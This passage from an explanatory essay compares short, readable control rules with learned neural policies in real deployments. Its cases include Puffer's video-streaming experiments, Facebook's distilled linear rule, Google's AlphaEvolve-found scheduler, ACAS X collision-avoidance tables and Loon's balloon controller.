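Pensieve stalled slightly less than the buffer rule but had clearly worse picture quality, so the policy learned in simulation didn't beat the simple one. Fugu stalled less than either and had better picture quality. People assigned to Fugu also stayed 5% to 9% longer than the others, but the difference came entirely from visits of more than three hours, and Yan and colleagues don't fully understand why.

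### Why the differences were hard to see

Only 4% of the streams in the main experiment stalled. The stalls totaled 7.9 days in 13.1 years of video, and the comparison of five policies on stalling depends on those few days. Viewing times also vary greatly, so a few very long visits on bad connections can change a policy's average.

With about two and a half years of video for each policy, the margin of error on the share of time stalled was still 13% to 21% of the measured value. If Pensieve's margin was a typical 17%, its true figure could be anywhere from 0.14% to 0.20%, a range that includes the buffer rule's 0.19%. Earlier studies had reported improvements of 3% to 25%, based on recorded connections or live tests that lasted hours or days. Yan and colleagues calculate that it takes about two years of video to reliably tell apart two policies whose true performance differs by 15%.

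This noise is also why Pensieve had to learn in a simulator. With live viewers, it would take far too long to find out whether a slightly different action improves the reward. Fugu's network has an easier task because it only predicts how long a chunk will take to arrive, and the correct answer is known a few seconds later for every chunk a viewer watches.

### What Fugu's network contributes

Fugu scores each version of a chunk by

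$$Q - |Q - Q_{\text{prev}}| - 100\,\max(T - B,\ 0)$$

where $Q$ is its picture quality, $Q_{\text{prev}}$ is the quality of the chunk before it, $T$ is the time it takes to arrive and $B$ is the amount of video in the buffer. The last term penalises stalls. Fugu looks for the sequence of five chunks with the highest expected total, sends the first chunk and plans again.

Suppose the buffer holds 3 seconds of video and the last chunk had a quality of 16. A large version of the next chunk has a quality of 17 and arrives in 1 second nine times out of ten, but in 3.5 seconds otherwise. It causes 0.05 seconds of stalling on average, so it scores 17 − 1 − 5 = 11. A small version has a quality of 15 and always arrives in time, so it scores 15 − 1 = 14, and Fugu would choose it. With a forecast of only the most likely time, 1 second, the large version would score 16 because the risk of stalling would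 be left out.

Yan and colleagues ran a version of Fugu with such single-number forecasts on Puffer, and it spent five times as large a share of its time stalled as the original. When they replaced the network with a linear formula trained on the same data, the share was 2.5 times the original's. Simplifying the forecast was a mistake here, even though the simplest policy of all did well. Fugu uses five fairly small networks, one for each chunk in the plan, each with two layers of 64 units and about 7,000 weights.

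The training data mattered at least as much as the network. Yan and colleagues also trained a version of Fugu in an emulator, which runs real software over artificial connections that replay recorded speeds. With real viewers, this version did far worse than every other policy, although its planner and network had the same design as the original's. The emulator results were also misleading for the other policies, which ranked differently with real viewers.

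Yan and colleagues retrained Pensieve on better data, the connection speeds recorded on Puffer, and it improved but remained significantly worse than the buffer rule. Pensieve also had two handicaps unrelated to being a neural network. Its reward was based on the amount of data per second instead of picture quality, and unlike the other four policies, it wasn't given the picture quality of each version of the coming chunks.

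Yan and colleagues retrained Fugu every day because of a common worry that neural networks go out of date, and were surprised that a copy frozen in February 2019 did about as well. *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (2024) reports that, over almost three years, daily retraining reduced stalling by about 4% and improved picture quality by 0.17% compared with the frozen copy. The frozen network therefore stayed reliable for years as the internet changed, even though people can't read it. Yan and colleagues still warn that an unfamiliar kind of connection could make it fail suddenly.

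### A network from a simulator wins after all

A learned policy has since outperformed the buffer rule, whose success in 2020 looked like good evidence that simple policies work better than learned ones in the real world. Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Plume*, trained a neural policy called Gelato by reinforcement learning in a simulator and ran it on Puffer for a year from October 2022. Gelato spent 81% less time stalled than the buffer rule, 78% less than the frozen copy of Fugu, and 75% less than CausalSim, a hand-designed rule that other researchers had tuned in simulation. Its picture quality was 0.15 decibels higher than the buffer rule's.

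Patel and colleagues attribute much of this to the choice of training examples. In two months of Puffer's records, fewer than 6.5% of connections were on average too slow for the sharpest version. An agent trained on a random sample therefore spends most of its time on connections where almost any policy works. Patel and colleagues sorted the recordings into groups of similar connections and gave rare groups as much training time as common ones. Gelato stalled 45% less than CausalSim without this step and 75% less with it, so the balanced training removed more than half of the remaining stalls.

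Gelato also avoids Pensieve's two disadvantages, because its reward counts picture quality and its inputs include the quality of the upcoming chunks. It performed better than Pensieve with 76% fewer parameters, though its network is still much too large for a person to read.

Gelato's success changes how to interpret the 2020 result. The buffer rule had outperformed a network trained with the wrong reward and unsuitable examples, and it lost its lead once other researchers corrected these problems. The rule still had the advantage of working from the start without training, whereas researchers needed several years to produce a neural policy that clearly beat it.

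### Facebook's three numbers

Facebook faced the same task on a much larger scale and chose to deploy a readable rule. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network in a simulator on more than 100,000 recordings from Facebook's own viewers. When they plotted its choices, they noticed that the boundaries between them were nearly straight lines. They therefore replaced it with a linear rule:

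$$\text{target size} = a x + b o + c$$

Here *x* is the predicted connection speed, *o* is the amount of video in the buffer, and *a*, *b* and *c* are the policy's only three parameters. The player calculates the target and picks the largest version below it. For example, with a target of 1 megabyte and versions of 0.4, 0.9 and 1.6 megabytes, it picks the 0.9-megabyte version.

To find the three numbers, Mao and colleagues sampled many combinations of speed and buffer. For each one, they took the network's probability of picking each version and used these probabilities to compute a weighted average of the sizes. They then fitted the formula to these averages by least squares. This is a basic form of distillation, with the network as the teacher.

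In simulation, the rule's average stall rate was 0.8% worse than the network's, and its picture quality was 0.6% worse. Mao and colleagues accepted this so that engineers could understand, check and maintain the policy, which runs inside the viewer's browser. The loss was larger for people with bad connections. At the 95th percentile, where only one session in twenty stalls more, the stall rate was 8.9% worse.

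They then tested the rule against Facebook's existing hand-written policy for a week, on more than 30 million viewing sessions. The new rule delivered 1.6% more data per second and 0.4% fewer stalls. On connections slower than 500 kilobits per second, it delivered 5.9% more data and 2.4% fewer stalls. The improvement in data rate was statistically clear on every day of the test, but Yan and colleagues point out that the overall change in stalls was not statistically clear, even with 30 million sessions.

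The network was never tested on real users, so the 0.8% comes only from the simulator, and the experiment doesn't show how the network would have performed live. The live test compared two policies that people had made simple enough to run in a browser. Reinforcement learning helped find better parameter values for one of them.

Mao and colleagues also tried training a linear policy directly with reinforcement learning, without a network. To their surprise, it did worse than the hand-written policy, even though a good linear policy existed. They suspect that policy-gradient training has trouble converging when the policy has so few parameters. This is consistent with the case for distillation, but they also say that when engineers have already chosen a simple form, tuning its numbers by other methods is currently more practical than reinforcement learning. With three numbers, engineers could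 try different settings in the simulator and keep the best.

The rule is also short partly because a separate Facebook module forecasts the connection speed, which is the rule's first input. An engineer who reads the formula still has to trust that forecast. Mao and colleagues expect that adding inputs such as the viewer's region or the video's content would require a neural network again.

### Seven lines in Google's data centres

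Google's scheduling software, Borg, decides which machine runs each job. Every job needs processor capacity and memory. If a machine runs out of one, whatever remains of the other is stranded, because no further job can use it. A good policy strands as little capacity as possible without knowing which jobs will arrive next.

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, print the rule that Google now uses. It takes seven lines of code and gives each machine the score

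$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

where *c* is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and *m* is the share of its free memory. Borg prefers the machine with the highest score, though it also considers other objectives. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory:

| Machine | Free processors | Free memory | *c* | *m* | Score |
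|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| B | 4 | 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.9 |
| C | 20 | 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |

The two fractions at the end of the formula add up to 2 when *c* and *m* are equal, and to more when they differ. Machine B would have 2 processors and 56 gigabytes left, so it comes last. Much of that memory would probably go to waste. The first two terms rank C above the other balanced machine because C has more room.

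An engineer can work this out in a few minutes, although the printed code is slightly misleading. It labels *c* and *m* "residuals", which suggests what is left over, but they are the shares that the job uses up. The naming error is easy to notice because the policy is only seven lines long.

### How a language model searches for a rule

AlphaEvolve, the system that found this rule, is a Google DeepMind program that uses language models to improve code. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the part that may change, and writes a function that runs any candidate and returns a score. In each cycle, AlphaEvolve picks an earlier program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores. A language model suggests an edit, the scoring function runs the edited program, and AlphaEvolve stores the program and its score in the database. High-scoring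 programs are more likely to be picked as starting points, but the database also keeps varied ones so that the search doesn't narrow to one idea too early.

Programs are hard to train by small adjustments, but this search needs only a score for each complete program. It is much more efficient than random editing because the language model was trained on a great deal of code and tends to suggest sensible changes. The method does not guarantee a short program. AlphaEvolve can edit hundreds of lines, but engineers who want a simple program can add simplicity to the score.

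The search for a scheduling rule started from the function Borg already used. It tested candidates in a simulator that replays past jobs and the machines available at the time. Novikov and colleagues tested the winner on recent records the search had not used, then introduced it across all of Google's data centres. Later measurements agreed with the simulator. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. It had been in use for more than a year by May 2025, according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

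Novikov and colleagues say they chose this approach over deep reinforcement learning partly because it performed better, and partly because people can interpret the code, find faults in it, predict what it will do and deploy it easily. By their account, Google, unlike Facebook, gave up no performance to get a readable policy. However, they give no scores for the reinforcement-learning alternative, so a reader can't tell how large the difference was or how much effort went into training the network.

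Borg first removes every machine that couldn't run the job, and the seven-line rule ranks only the rest. A bad rule could therefore waste capacity, but it couldn't put a job on a machine without enough memory. The rule can be this short because other, much longer software already enforces the requirements that must always be met.

### More rules from the same kind of search

Google has since used AlphaEvolve to find other policies of this type. One is a rule for splitting large calculations into pieces that suit the company's AI chips. Engineers used half of a set of real calculations to search for the rule and the other half to test it. The new rule made the calculations 23% faster on average than the experts' rule and shortened the training of Google's Gemini models by 1%. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026) also describes rules for what to delete from a full cache, which took two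 days to find instead of months, and rules for reorganising stored data in Spanner, Google's database, which cut extra writing by 20%.

Google hasn't published these later rules as it did the scheduling rule, so they show that program search is useful but not that the policies it finds are short. The same update describes an electricity grid project in which AlphaEvolve improved a neural network instead of replacing it. The share of problems for which the network found a workable solution rose from 14% to over 88%. Program search can therefore help people who favour large networks as well as people who want to avoid them.

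*Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) describes PolicySmith, an academic prototype that uses a small language model to write rules for caches. A cache keeps copies of recently used data, and its rule decides what to delete when it is full. The model wrote 25 candidate rules per round for 20 rounds, starting each round from the two best so far. The candidates in each search competed on one recording of a real computer's requests, and Dwivedula and colleagues ran a separate search for each of eight recordings.

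Each of the eight winning rules matched or beat 14 existing methods on the recording used to find it. On other recordings from the same collection, the best rule beat every existing method 64% of the time, and the weakest rule did so only 14% of the time. On average across each collection, even the strongest new rules came second to an older hand-written one. Dwivedula and colleagues weren't aiming for a rule that works everywhere, since engineers could run a new search whenever conditions change. But the results show that a short policy can perform much better on its training data than on other data.

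The rules are readable in a limited sense. One gives an item 20 points for each time it has been used, subtracts its age divided by 300 and its size divided by 500, and then makes several further adjustments. Each step is sensible, because popular, recent and small items are worth keeping. But the only justification for the number 300 is that it scored well on one recording.

Dwivedula and colleagues also wrote rules for congestion control, which decides how fast a computer sends data over a shared network. These rules run inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, where code on this path must not use ordinary decimal arithmetic or loops of unlimited length. A short program can follow these restrictions, but they make a typical neural network awkward to install. According to Dwivedula and colleagues, neural networks also make decisions more slowly, need complicated arrangements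 for training and updating, and raise safety concerns. Comparing policies only by their returns leaves out these practical problems.

### Tables that replace hand-written rules in the cockpit

Aviation has moved in the opposite direction. Large passenger aircraft carry a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend if a collision threatens. The established system, TCAS II, follows rules that experts wrote and revised over decades. Roughly, it estimates how many seconds remain until the two aircraft are closest and gives an instruction when that number falls below a threshold. The experts added many conditions for special cases, and each one made it harder to predict the effect of the next.

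MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed a successor, ACAS X, for the US Federal Aviation Administration, and standards bodies in the United States and Europe approved the version for large aircraft in 2018. Nobody wrote its decisions by hand. The engineers described how aircraft are likely to move and how pilots respond, including pilots who react late or not at all. They gave a collision a very high cost, and each alert or change of instruction a small one. A computer then calculated the expected cost of every instruction in every situation, working backwards from the moment when the aircraft are closest:

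$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The first term is the immediate cost of giving instruction *a* in situation *s*. The rest is the average cost from the next situation onwards, assuming the best instruction each time.

For example, suppose a collision has a penalty of 1,000 and an alert has a penalty of 5. If the chance of a collision without an alert is 1%, the expected penalty for giving no alert is 10. If a "climb" instruction reduces the chance to 0.1%, its expected penalty is 5 + 1 = 6, so the system gives the instruction. If the chance without an alert were only 0.3%, the expected penalty for giving no alert would be 3, and the system would give no alert.

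A computer on the ground does all the planning for ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, and stores the results in large numeric tables. In flight, the equipment on board only looks up the current situation in those tables, so the aircraft carries a very long rule but computes no plan. In simulated encounters, ACAS X reduced the estimated risk of collision compared with the older TCAS II and gave fewer unnecessary alerts.

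The tables are complicated, but people only have to agree on a model of how aircraft move, a list of costs and a textbook method of calculation. If pilots find the system interrupts them too often, engineers can raise the cost of an alert and recalculate, instead of searching thousands of lines for the right one to change. Sutton's essay recommends this kind of simplicity, in which a simple method produces a complicated policy.

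Nobody can read the tables in full, but a computer can go through them entry by entry, so a policy can be checked thoroughly without being readable. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University worked out mathematically when an instruction is safe, compared an early version of the tables with these conditions, and found situations where its advice was unsafe.

The tables for ACAS Xu, the version for drones, took up about 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for the computer on a small aircraft. Researchers trained neural networks to imitate the tables, which reduced the size to about 3 megabytes. This reverses the usual roles in distillation, because the network is the shorter description of the policy, by a factor of several hundred. But it is harder to check than the tables. Verification researchers have since used these networks as a standard test for their methods.

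### Balloons that steer by changing height

Loon, a sister company of Google, provided internet access from balloons in the stratosphere. The balloons had no engines for moving sideways, so to stay near the people they served, they had to rise or sink into wind blowing in a useful direction. Forecasts of these winds are often wrong, a balloon can measure the wind only where it is, and changing height uses power that has to last through the night.

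Loon had a capable hand-designed controller for its balloons. Its engineers and researchers at Google trained a network by reinforcement learning in a simulator that used past wind records and added random errors to them, so that the network wouldn't rely on perfect forecasts. In a 39-day comparison over the Pacific Ocean, published in *Nature* in 2020, the network kept balloons within 50 kilometres of their target 79% of the time, compared with 72% for the older controller, and its balloons used less power. Loon used the network to position balloons in several parts of the world before closing in 2021.

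This task has several of the features that seem to call for a complicated policy. The best choice depends on the wind at many heights, how uncertain each estimate is, the time of day and the remaining power. Moving away from the target now may also let the balloon return sooner. Mistakes develop slowly, since a balloon in the wrong layer drifts off over hours, so operators have time to notice and intervene even if they can't read the network.

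### Who has to read the policy

The companies in these cases chose readable rules where their own engineers had to work on the policy. Google's engineers have to find out quickly why jobs are piling up on the wrong machines, and Facebook's have to maintain code that runs in millions of browsers. Viewers notice stalls and pilots need clear instructions, but neither they nor Loon's customers ever read the policy, however short it is. Their evidence that it works has to come from testing.

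Puffer's policies didn't need to be readable because bad ones could be found safely in live use. A poor choice of picture quality annoys a viewer for a few seconds, and randomly assigning viewers to policies eventually reveals which policies are worse. In aviation, where engineers can't learn from live failures in this way, being able to check a policy thoroughly seems to have mattered more than being able to read it. The industry accepted very large tables instead of requiring short rules because engineers could examine the tables by computer and test them in enormous numbers of simulated encounters.

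### How far to trust the simulator

Most of these projects used a simulator to find or tune the policy, and their results depended largely on how good the simulator was. The simulator for Google's scheduling rule was accurate partly because the task is easy to simulate. The machines and the jobs' requirements are on record, and the choice of machine probably has little effect on which jobs people submit next. The 0.7% gain therefore carried over from the simulator to the data centres.

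An internet connection is much harder to imitate. Other people's traffic changes all the time, and the size of a chunk affects how fast it travels. The emulator-trained version of Fugu failed for this reason. Gelato later succeeded with training in simulation, so Fugu's failure isn't a good argument for simple policies. Loon's engineers dealt with the gap between simulation and reality by adding errors to the simulated winds. ACAS X's simulator has to be trustworthy from the start, because real near-collisions are too rare for engineers to correct it quickly.

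With a good simulator, a program search can test thousands of short rules and a network can practise for years of simulated time. If the simulator is poor, the buffer rule has an advantage because it needs no training in one. But the short cache rules show that a program with numbers tuned to one recording can have the same weakness as a network. The wind-farm controller has run only in simulation, so this difficulty still lies ahead.

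### Failures that nobody publishes

Apart from Puffer's, most of the live figures come from the organisation that built the policy. Google's announcements list successful rules but omit how many others did well in the simulator and then worse than expected in the data centres. Facebook's failed attempt to train a linear policy directly gets a few sentences in a paper about something that worked. Companies have little reason to write about trying a network and keeping their old rule because they found no improvement, or about trying a short rule and going back to their network.

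Published cases therefore probably exaggerate how often a new policy of either kind beats the old one. They also leave out the many simple controllers that nobody has tried to replace, so one can't use them to estimate what share of real tasks a short policy can handle.

Puffer is the main exception. Yan and colleagues reported that their daily retraining brought no benefit and that some versions of their own system failed badly. They also publish new data every week and let other researchers test policies on the same viewers, so Patel and colleagues were able to overturn the most quoted result favouring the simple rule. Nobody outside Google can check the seven-line scheduler's reported win over a reinforcement-learning policy, because the company owns the simulator, the job records and that policy.
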